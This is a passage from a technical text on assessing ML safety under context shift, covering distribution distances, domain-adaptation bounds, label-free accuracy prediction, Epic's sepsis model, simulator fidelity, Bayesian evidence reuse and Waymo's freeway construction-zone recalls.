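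An assessor who suspects fog can test for its effect by adding artificial fog to 10% of the stored photographs from the old region and running the classifier again. If the error rate rises from 1% to about 2% by day and from 5% to about 8% at night, fog is enough to explain the observed changes in the day and night error rates, provided that the artificial fog resembles the fog in the new region.

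## Measuring how similar two operating contexts are

A developer with a year of good results from Britain wants to sell the sign classifier in Ireland. The developer has to decide before any Irish driver relies on the car, so explaining a fall in performance afterwards would come too late. How useful the British results are for this decision depends on how similar the two operating contexts are, and Ashmore and colleagues had no good way to measure that similarity.

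Comparing photographs pixel by pixel does not work. Darkening a photograph by 50 grey levels almost everywhere produces a Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of roughly 12,500 from the original. Changing a 30 speed limit sign to an 80 might alter 1,500 pixels by 210 levels, a distance of about 8,100. By this measure, a passing cloud changes the photograph more than a different speed limit does. Counting exact matches does not work either, because two photographs are almost never identical and two samples from the same road would therefore look completely different.

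### Four kinds of measure

An assessor can describe each context by a few named conditions and compare how often each combination occurs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, use weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, with two levels each, which gives 32 combinations. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of combination i in the two contexts, their total variation distance is

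TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The measure runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the two contexts in the probability of any set of combinations. The commuter and the night-shift worker, who see 10% and 40% of their signs at night, are 0.3 apart. Calculating the measure requires records of conditions but no photographs, and weather and traffic statistics can supply some of those records. It misses differences in any condition that nobody listed. For example, Britain and Ireland might match on all 32 combinations, but Irish motorway signs show 120, and the British classifier has no class for that number.

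A domain classifier, which Cai and colleagues also use, needs no such list, because it learns from unlabelled images to tell the two contexts apart. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, turn its error rates into a divergence:

d = 2(1 − a − b),

where a is the share of old images that the best available classifier assigns to the new context, and b is the share of new images that it assigns to the old one. Guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 2. If the classifier gets 30% of each set wrong, d is 0.8. A weak domain classifier can overlook an important difference, while a strong one may separate the contexts perfectly by a date stamp that has no effect on sign reading.

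Kernel distances start from a function k(x, y) that scores how alike two images are, often exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²). The best known is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where E is the average, x and x′ are random images from the old context, and y and y′ are from the new one. It is large when images resemble others from their own context more than those from the other context. The width σ matters, because with a very small σ all images look unrelated and with a very large one they all look the same. Optimal transport instead measures the least average distance over which one would have to move the images of one context to turn them into those of the other. If a tenth of the images drop in brightness from 200 to 80 and the rest stay the same, the distance in brightness is 0.1 × 120 = 12 grey levels. Both methods need only unlabelled samples. However, both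 rely on a distance between single images, so on raw pixels they inherit the cloud problem, and the number of samples that optimal transport needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Developers therefore often compute such distances on the activations of a late layer of the model, which should respond more to digits than to brightness. But these activations come from the model under assessment. If the model represents an Irish 80 exactly as it represents a British 60, the distance between them is zero, even though the model will misread the 80 with full confidence.

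Training a network to make two contexts look alike in feature space can make its features less useful for classification. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a network trained so that its features would not reveal the context. The best possible classifier on those features made far more errors across the two contexts than the best possible classifier on the features of an ordinary pre-trained network. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), methods of this kind, including one that uses a kernel distance, often align backgrounds or colours instead of the features that determine the correct answer. Some of these methods did worse than ordinary training on the paper's three benchmarks with misleading correlations.

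### What a small distance leaves open

The total variation distance between two contexts limits how much the probability of any event can differ between them, including the event that the classifier errs. Suppose the distance between Britain and a new context is only 0.01, measured over images together with their correct answers. A classifier that fails with probability 0.001 in Britain could then fail with probability as high as 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 in the new context, even though the two contexts look almost identical. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) states the same limit in terms of accuracy.

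This worst case occurs if we replace 1% of the British images, choosing only ones the classifier reads correctly, with images of electronic signs that it always misreads. The classifier then fails eleven times as often.

To guarantee that the failure probability at most doubles, the assessor would have to show that the distance is no more than 0.001. With the 32 combinations above, at the frequencies that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume, the assessor would need more than four million records for sampling noise alone to average 0.001 or less. By comparison, testing on 1,500 labelled images from the new context without error would directly support an upper bound of 0.002 on the failure probability, with 95% confidence.

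A large distance can also be harmless. If a new camera prints the date in a corner of every image, all the new images fall outside the old distribution and the total variation distance is 1, but the component's answers may not change.

The comparison therefore has to concentrate on what causes failures. If each slice has an error rate eᵢ that stays the same in both contexts, the failure probability changes by

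Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · eᵢ.

The night-shift worker's context has 30% of use shifted from day to night compared with the commuter's, which raises the failure probability by 0.3 × (3% − 0.5%) = 0.75 percentage points. If the same 30% shifted between two types of road with equal error rates, the total variation distance would still be 0.3, but the failure probability would not change. The formula requires labelled results from every slice, and it fails if the new context contains a condition that the old one lacked.

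Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an autonomous vehicle in one city, where adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer. From this they assign 90% confidence to the claim that summer is no worse than winter, and use that figure to decide how much weight to give the winter evidence. Deriving the 90% from these percentages takes judgement, because adverse scenarios are not equally dangerous. Suppose the winter scenarios were mostly rain and the vehicle failed in 10% of them, while the summer scenarios were mostly low sun and it failed in 20%. Adverse scenarios would then contribute 1.4 percentage points to the failure probability in winter and 1.8 in summer.

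### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that replaces total variation with a distance that is never larger and that finite samples can estimate. It applies to classifiers with two possible answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in a family H satisfies

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½d + 4√[(2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

- **error_old(h)** is the classifier's error rate in the old context, which the developer can estimate from existing labelled tests.
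- **d** is a divergence estimated from m unlabelled images from each context. It considers pairs of classifiers in H, finds the pair whose rate of disagreement differs most between the contexts, and doubles that difference. It ignores any difference between the contexts that cannot affect such disagreements.
- **The square root** allows for the limited number of images. Here v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points to which classifiers in H can assign labels in every possible way.
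- **λ** is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single classifier in H achieves.

A linear classifier on 99 features has a VC dimension v of 100. With 10,000 images from each context and δ = 5%, the square-root term alone is 1.78, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 23 million images from each context, and deep networks, whose VC dimensions are far larger, would need even more.

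More unlabelled images do not help estimate λ, because it depends on the correct answers in the new context. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually requires at least some labelled data from that context. For example, two hospitals could have identical patients but define a disease differently, so that their diagnoses differ for 5% of patients. Comparing their unlabelled records would show no difference, but no model can match both definitions for those patients, so λ is at least 0.05.

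Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the most relevant case for adapting a model. Assuming a small λ is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to try adaptation, but an assurer with a target of 0.001 needs evidence for it, since even a λ of 0.005 exceeds the target. Anyone who collects enough labelled images to show that λ is small could use them to test the classifier directly.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

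Another approach predicts accuracy in the new context directly, without measuring a distance. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on shifted data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, on axes stretched near 0 and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation when models trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on a newly collected version of that dataset, and 98.4% when models were tested on satellite images from later years.

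By contrast, on tissue images from a new hospital, models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95%. Even where accuracies in the two contexts follow a line, locating it takes labelled data from the new context. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids the need for these labels by measuring how often pairs of models agree. It reports that where accuracies follow a line, agreement rates follow nearly the same one.

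Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method for predicting accuracy from unlabeled inputs can work for every kind of shift. Even complete knowledge of the old context and the new inputs does not determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy without further assumptions that fix how the new inputs relate to their correct answers.

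A simple case makes the reason clear. Suppose all signs are 50s or 60s, half of each, and dirt makes a fifth of the 60s look like 50s. The classifier goes by appearance, so it is wrong about 10% of signs. In total, 60% of the images look like a 50, and a sixth of those are really 60s. In a new region, only 40% of the images look like a 50. There are at least two explanations:

- The region has more 60 signs and they are just as dirty. Then three quarters of its signs are 60s, a fifth of those look like 50s, and the error rate is 15%.
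- The region has more 60 signs but they are cleaner, so that a sixth of the images that look like a 50 are still really 60s. Then the error rate is 6.7%.

The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so the developer cannot use them to determine whether the error rate has risen or fallen, however many there are.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of old images below it equals the classifier's error rate on those images. The share of new images below the same threshold is the predicted error rate on the new images. For example, if the classifier errs on 2% of British images, the developer sets the threshold so that 2% of British images fall below it. If 5% of Irish images fall below that threshold, the predicted Irish error rate is 5%. The table shows the average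 prediction error, in percentage points, for ATC and for simply using the model's average confidence as its predicted accuracy.

| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts such as newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Animals, familiar subtypes, shifted images | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Animals, subtypes absent from training | 26.1 | 11.4 |
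| Objects, subtypes absent from training | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC is clearly better, but it does worst on new subtypes, and the electronic signs would be a new subtype. Fitting a line between accuracy and a measure of shift doesn't solve this either. Garg and colleagues fitted one on familiar animal subtypes, using the fall in average confidence as the measure. On new subtypes, its predictions were off by 13.3 points, compared with 10.2 for ATC without any fitting. Even the smallest error in the table, 0.8 points, is eight times a failure probability of 0.001.

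Later work examined when the straight-line relation breaks. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can reverse it, so that models more accurate in the old context are less accurate in the new one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found such reversals within standard benchmarks that appear to follow the line. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted data for the subset where old and new accuracy were most negatively correlated.

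For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 (77%). Models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining of the lungs). A hospital that chose the model with the best overall accuracy could therefore be choosing a worse one for most of its patients. A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, but the researchers confirmed these on models the search had not used, and random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The affected subset can be much smaller. In a dataset of sketches, the largest one with a clear reversal contained only 6% of the images.

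### The Epic sepsis model

Context can matter a great deal even among hospitals that use the same software. For example, in 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

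Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. But *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covered 38,455 hospital stays, found an AUC of 0.63. At standard alert thresholds, the model caught 33% of the inpatients who developed sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The meta-analysis found an AUC of 0.65 over 922,754 cases and attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUCs from external validations ranging from 0.47 to 0.83.

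Part of the gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 result came from the labels. One of the 2021 researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, while the researchers used a clinical definition. λ measures this kind of difference, which cannot be detected from unlabelled patient records. The patients differed too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Comparing hospitals for this model should start with those three factors.

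Epic released a second version in 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own past patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
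|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. But thresholds do not transfer between hospitals, and if Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of cases there. Because each hospital had tuned the model to its own patients, the study compares four related models rather than one model in four contexts, so the AUCs do not measure how well an untuned copy would perform at another hospital. The AUCs also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, who made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases depending on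 the site. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally.

### Simulators and scenario suites

A simulator is also an operating context. Its scenarios may occur with different frequencies than on the road, and the vehicle may behave differently in a simulated scenario than in the real one.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' 2025 method addresses the frequencies. It compares a scenario suite, the set of scenarios used in testing, with the conditions that the vehicle will meet on the road. Since nobody knows the real frequencies exactly, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate the share of combination i as

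(n₀yᵢ + kᵢ) / (n₀ + n),

where yᵢ is the share that experts or statistics suggest, kᵢ is the number of times the combination occurs among n observed scenarios, and n₀ is the weight of the prior estimate, expressed as a number of scenarios. They vary n₀ from 5 to 20 and report the distance as an interval instead of a single figure.

In their example, a suite of 1,600 scenarios deliberately contains extra bad weather, urban roads, night driving, heavy traffic and low speeds. The probabilities they list give a total variation distance of about 0.11 between the suite and the assumed pattern of real driving. However, they report a distance of only 0.001 to 0.005 and call the suite highly representative.

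The reported distances are probably so small because the researchers used the suite's own 1,600 scenarios as the observations of real driving. If so, the estimate can hardly differ from the suite, and the distance must grow in proportion to n₀/(n₀ + 1,600), as the reported distances for n₀ = 5, 10 and 20 do almost exactly. An independent sample of 1,600 scenarios would typically lie about 0.05 from its own source by chance alone, at least ten times the reported distance. The interval in the example therefore includes uncertainty about n₀ but almost none about real driving. The method could still be useful with independent road records, and the researchers identify the dependence between suite and road data as a problem for future work.

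For the vehicle's behaviour, the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues on scenario-based testing defines risk estimation fidelity. A simulator has (ε, α) fidelity if

P(|simulated estimate − road estimate| < ε) > 1 − α,

where both estimates are failure probabilities per scenario. The earlier near-miss example used ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05. Three things contribute to the gap between the estimates: sampling error in the simulator, sampling error on the road, and the simulator's bias, which is the difference between the two true rates. More tests reduce the sampling errors, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

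In that example, the simulator first reached a probability of 0.83 against the required 0.95. Doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000 raised it to 0.91. Unlimited simulation at the same near-miss rate would raise it only to about 0.92, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. The tolerance is also so wide that, given enough data, a simulator with a true rate of 1.5% would pass even if the road rate were 3.4%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relative error often matters more in a real safety case.

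They also warn that two close estimates can come from very different failures. Suppose the real and simulated vehicles both have an overall near-miss rate of 3.4%, but all the real near misses happen in rain, which makes up 20% of driving, and all the simulated ones happen in heavy traffic. The simulator passes because the overall rates match. If the vehicle then moves to a city where it rains 40% of the time and traffic is the same, the real rate doubles to 6.8% and the simulated rate stays at 3.4%. Comparing the rates slice by slice would expose the mismatch, but 17 near misses on the road are too few to divide among many slices.

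## Deciding how much old evidence counts in a new context

Even a careful comparison of Britain and Ireland will probably find both similarities and differences, so the developer has to decide how much the sign classifier's British results should count in Ireland. In their 2026 paper on reusing evidence, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that assessors currently either count old evidence in full or discard it. Suppose the classifier has read 3,000 random British signs without an error. If assessors count those results in full, the upper bound on its Irish failure probability is 0.1% before anyone has tested it on an Irish road. If they discard the results, there is no bound, and the developer needs another 3,000 tests without an error to get back to 0.1%.

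Several industries have principles that support reusing evidence. A "proven in use" argument, included in the safety standards IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, relies on a record of operation without dangerous failures. Other principles compare a new or changed system with an accepted one. Transport engineers ask whether it is "globally at least equivalent", and the American medical regulator, the FDA, asks for "substantial equivalence". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues group all of these principles under "no worse than the existing system". They point out that none of the principles specifies how strongly a belief that the new situation is no worse should affect the safety claim. An assessor who is 90% sure that Ireland is no harder than Britain effectively has to treat that belief as certain or ignore it.

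### Reweighting by slice

The simplest method between these extremes keeps the old error rate for each condition and updates how often each condition occurs, as in the comparison of the commuter with the night-shift worker. With error rates of 0.001 by day and 0.01 at night, the old mix of 90% day and 10% night images gives a failure probability of 0.0019, and a new, even mix gives 0.0055. Full reuse would understate the new figure by a factor of almost three.

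The new figure is also less certain. If the old rates come from 10,000 random images, only about 1,000 are night images, with about 10 errors among them. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.0009 for the old mix and ±0.0031 for the new one, because the night rate now has five times the weight. About 2,200 random images from the new context would estimate the new figure as precisely as the 10,000 old ones do.

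The method works only if the error rates within slices stay the same in the new context, which they may not if most British night images come from lit towns and most Irish ones from unlit country roads. Finer slices reduce this risk but leave fewer images in each. A small labelled sample from the new context can test the assumption. If the night error rate is 0.01, the component should make about 5 errors on 500 Irish night images, so 15 would be clear evidence that the rate is higher in Ireland.

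The new context also must not contain a slice that the old one lacked. Suppose 2% of Irish images show a type of electronic sign that never appeared in the British tests. An assessor who cautiously assumes that the classifier misreads all of these images adds 0.02 to the failure probability, nearly four times the contribution of everything else combined. But the developer can test that slice separately. If the classifier reads 59 such images without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for the slice is 5%, which limits the slice's contribution to 0.001.

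### One prior for two contexts

Reweighting needs an error rate for every slice. The 2026 framework of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues needs only the overall record from each context and some prior beliefs. It extends conservative Bayesian inference to a pair of contexts. In their example of winter and summer driving in one city, let x_A be the vehicle's unknown probability of failure per scenario in winter, and x_B the same for summer. The assessor states three beliefs:

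- P(x_A ≤ ε) = θ: with confidence θ, the winter rate meets an engineering goal ε.
- P(x_B ≤ ε) = θ: with the same confidence, so does the summer rate.
- P(x_B ≤ x_A) = φ: with confidence φ, summer is no worse than winter.

The vehicle then completes n_A winter scenarios and n_B summer scenarios without a failure. For any prior on the pair of rates, each pair gets the weight

prior probability × (1 − x_A)^n_A × (1 − x_B)^n_B,

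and the confidence that the summer rate is at most p is the share of the total weight on pairs with x_B ≤ p. The framework reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with the three beliefs can produce.

The example uses ε = 0.0001, p = 0.001, θ = 0.8 and φ = 0.9. With 200 clean summer scenarios, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 0.844 with no winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. They also report that 1,000 winter scenarios replace roughly 120 summer ones, which would be a modest but useful reduction in summer testing.

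The reported confidences seem to be too high. They are meant to be lower bounds over all permitted priors, so one permitted prior with a lower result is enough to refute them. The prior in this table satisfies all three beliefs:

| Winter rate | Summer rate | Prior probability | Weight after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.7 | 0.621 |
| 0 | just above 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.082 |
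| just above 0.001 | just above 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0 |

The claim about summer is true in the first and last rows, so the confidence is 0.621/0.733 = 0.847, well below 0.899. Without the winter scenarios, the same prior gives 0.827 instead of 0.844. The formula for a single context also gives 0.827. The bound is still violated without the absurd extremes of a vehicle that fails in every winter scenario and one that never fails. Replacing both winter rates with values at or just above 0.0001 raises the confidence to only 0.872. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

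The reported exchange rate doesn't match the reported confidences either. By the single-context formula, raising confidence from 0.844 to 0.899 would take about 550 more summer scenarios, not the reported 120. With the prior in the table, the 1,000 winter scenarios count for at most about 160 summer ones, so the exchange rate may be roughly right even though the confidences are not.

### Why more old evidence stops helping

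Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that the benefit of winter evidence levels off, and the table shows why. A clean winter makes the third row, in which the vehicle is bad in both seasons, less likely. It doesn't help rule out the second row, in which the vehicle is good in winter and bad in summer. That row contains the 10% chance the assessor gives to summer being worse, and only summer driving can reduce it.

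A very long winter record even lowers confidence. The second row assumes a perfect winter vehicle, so a clean record fits it slightly better than it fits the first row, and the difference grows with every scenario. With the prior in the table, confidence peaks at 0.858 after about 2,200 winter scenarios and falls to 0.755 after 10,000, which is lower than the 0.827 from discarding the winter evidence. The assessor could delay this decline by justifying a limit on how much more dangerous summer can be than winter.

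The result depends heavily on φ, the confidence that summer is no worse. The next table shows upper limits on the guaranteed confidence, calculated with the same evidence and priors of the same form.

| φ | Guaranteed confidence at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.922 |
| 0.95 | 0.885 |
| 0.9 | 0.847 |
| 0.8 | 0.765 |
| Winter evidence discarded | 0.827 |

If φ is below about 0.875, using the winter evidence gives a weaker guarantee than discarding it. The value of 0.9 is barely high enough, and it is only a judgement based on summer's lower share of adverse scenarios. The researchers plan to derive φ from their measure of how well a set of scenarios represents real driving. But that measure is a distance, which is the same in both directions, so it can show that two seasons differ but not which is more dangerous.

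### Moving to a new city or a new version

The 2020 paper on autonomous vehicles by Zhao and colleagues had already applied this kind of reasoning to a move between cities. In city A, the assessor starts with 90% confidence in the engineering goal, so the vehicle's 69 million fatality-free miles there are just enough, as in the earlier example, for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. For city B, the assessor has only a confidence φ that it is no worse than A. The distance the vehicle must then drive in B to support the same claim depends on φ:

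| φ | Fatality-free miles needed in city B |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 0.99 | About 19 million |
| 0.8 | About 170 million |

A doubt of one percentage point adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At φ = 0.8, the vehicle needs more than twice as many miles in city B as it did in city A, although the assessor thinks B is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had direct grounds to believe that the vehicle met its goal in A, but for B has only the weaker belief carried over from A.

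Here too, a very long record in A eventually counts against B, an effect that Zhao and colleagues call "too good to be true". By their formula with φ = 0.99, the vehicle would need no driving in B after about 93 million miles in A, but it would need testing in B again beyond about 14 billion.

The same theorem also applies to a vehicle that stays in one city and gets new software. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues also studied this problem in 2020 for a software system replaced by one that assessors think is better. Salako, Strigini and Zhao extended the approach in 2021 to more general claims of improvement.

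An assessor can usually find better evidence for φ when the software changes than when the context does, because both versions of the software can run on the same inputs. Suppose a retrained sign classifier corrects 40 of the old version's errors on a random test set and makes 10 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split this favourable less than once in 10,000 tests. An assessor cannot compare two cities this way, because a vehicle cannot meet the same traffic in both. The comparison of versions covers only the conditions in the test set, and the new version may still be worse in rare conditions.

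### Expanding in stages

Regulators often let a new system operate on a small scale first and then allow more use as its record grows. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains the reasoning with aircraft. The Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. That many test flights cannot support a prediction for the whole life of an aircraft type, but the certifier initially needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months of a larger fleet.

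Bishop and colleagues formalised this approach for autonomous vehicles as "confidence bootstrapping". According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), it combines staged deployment with conservative lower bounds on the probability of operating without failure over a limited future period.

A simple version of the calculation shows how the size of each stage matters. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the system will never fail, and knows nothing about its failure rate q if it can. After r clean trips, the probability that the next n are also clean is at least the minimum over q of

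[0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)^(r+n)] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)^r].

For long records, this depends almost entirely on the ratio of n to r.

| Length of next stage compared with the record so far | Chance of a failure in the next stage, at most |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.4% |
| Equal | 2.6% |
| Ten times | 7.3% |

If every stage has the same number of trips, the record grows relative to the next stage and the bound keeps falling. If each stage instead has as many trips as the whole record before it, the bound stays at 2.6% no matter how many clean stages the system completes. A company that expands its fleet exponentially may therefore never gain much confidence about its next stage.

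California also requires testing in stages. Under rules approved in April 2026, makers of light autonomous vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If a vehicle drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the 95% upper bound on its injury crash rate is 60 per million miles. Human drivers have about 4 injury crashes per million miles on city streets in the places where Waymo operates, so completing a stage cannot show that a vehicle is nearly as safe as a human driver.

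The bootstrapping argument also assumes that the next stage resembles the earlier ones in everything but size. But companies often expand into new cities or onto new types of road, which the old record may not cover.

### Waymo's record and the freeway closures

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities and publishes one of the largest safety records of any autonomous vehicle. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

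To make the comparison fair, Waymo uses a form of reweighting by slice. It divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by how much its own cars drive there. It can't do the same for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that variation comes from the human crash rate, which is 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 0.86 in Los Angeles and 0.67 in San Francisco. In a new city that resembled Los Angeles, the best estimate of the reduction would be 65%, not 82%.

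An earlier independent study shows how an average can hide a worse result in one city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Across four markets, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had more. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different period and type of crash.

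On freeways, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed areas. Waymo reviewed six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, a filing with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. The recall report gave two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

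Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered another active closure, on Route 101 near San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones and an incident in which a car seemed to try to get past a police traffic break (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway driving in its other markets as well (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Later that month, Waymo issued two further recalls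 covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

The 82% figure gave no information about this slice because it covers only surface streets. According to Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The figure also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cars that drive through a closed construction zone without hitting anything. Including freeways might not have exposed the problem. If Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers on 1% of their miles and at their usual rate on the rest, the overall reduction would fall by less than one percentage point.

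The closures do not refute the 82% figure either. Waymo's cars can avoid crashes on city streets much better than human drivers do and still fail to recognise closed freeway lanes reliably. The DMV's order reflects this by restricting freeway driving while leaving the city service running. Waymo also presents its crash record as a post-deployment check on its safety process, and bases the claim that a software release is "safe enough" on a separate safety case.

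The developer had good reason to consider the June update an improvement, and it may well have been one. But nobody can calculate the size of the improvement from the public reports, because they count the closures that cars entered but not those that cars handled correctly. The 16 entries were also far from independent. They happened on only four days, which suggests that a closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse others.

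The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Each closure should count as one test in that demonstration, no matter how many cars pass it. If Waymo's cars entered none of about 300 varied closures, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in a hundred.

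## Evaluating a model while it is in service

A misread speed sign is usually harder to notice than a car driving in among the cones of a closed lane. Once the sign classifier is in service, nobody routinely labels its images, so the correct labels are available late or not at all. Meanwhile, the weather, roads and signs change, and the right balance between different kinds of error may change even within one drive.

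### Balancing misses against false alarms

Suppose another component in the car scores each camera image for hazards, such as a child about to step into the road, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. At threshold A, it misses 2% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless images. At the stricter threshold B, it misses 10% and raises a false alarm on 2%. If a miss costs 100 units and a false alarm costs 1, the average cost per image is

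100 · π · m + (1 − π) · f,

where π is the share of images that show a hazard, m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate.

| Share of images with a hazard | Threshold A | Threshold B | Alarm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as outside a school | 0.195 | 0.519 | 5.000 |
| 0.1%, as on an empty motorway | 0.102 | 0.030 | 0.100 |

A is much better outside the school. On the motorway it is slightly worse than having no alarm at all.

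A ROC curve plots detections against false alarms. Threshold B is the point at 2% false alarms and 90% detection, and A is the point at 10% and 98%. A designer can't choose between these points from the curve alone, because it doesn't show how serious each type of error is or how often hazards occur. Those two factors set the minimum slope at which moving from B to A is worthwhile, which here is (1 − π)/(100π). The move adds 8 percentage points to both detection and false alarms, so its slope is 1. The minimum is 0.19 outside the school and 9.99 on the motorway, so A is the better threshold outside the school and B is better on the motorway.

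A cost curve makes the choice easier to see. Its horizontal axis is

x = 100π / (100π + 1 − π),

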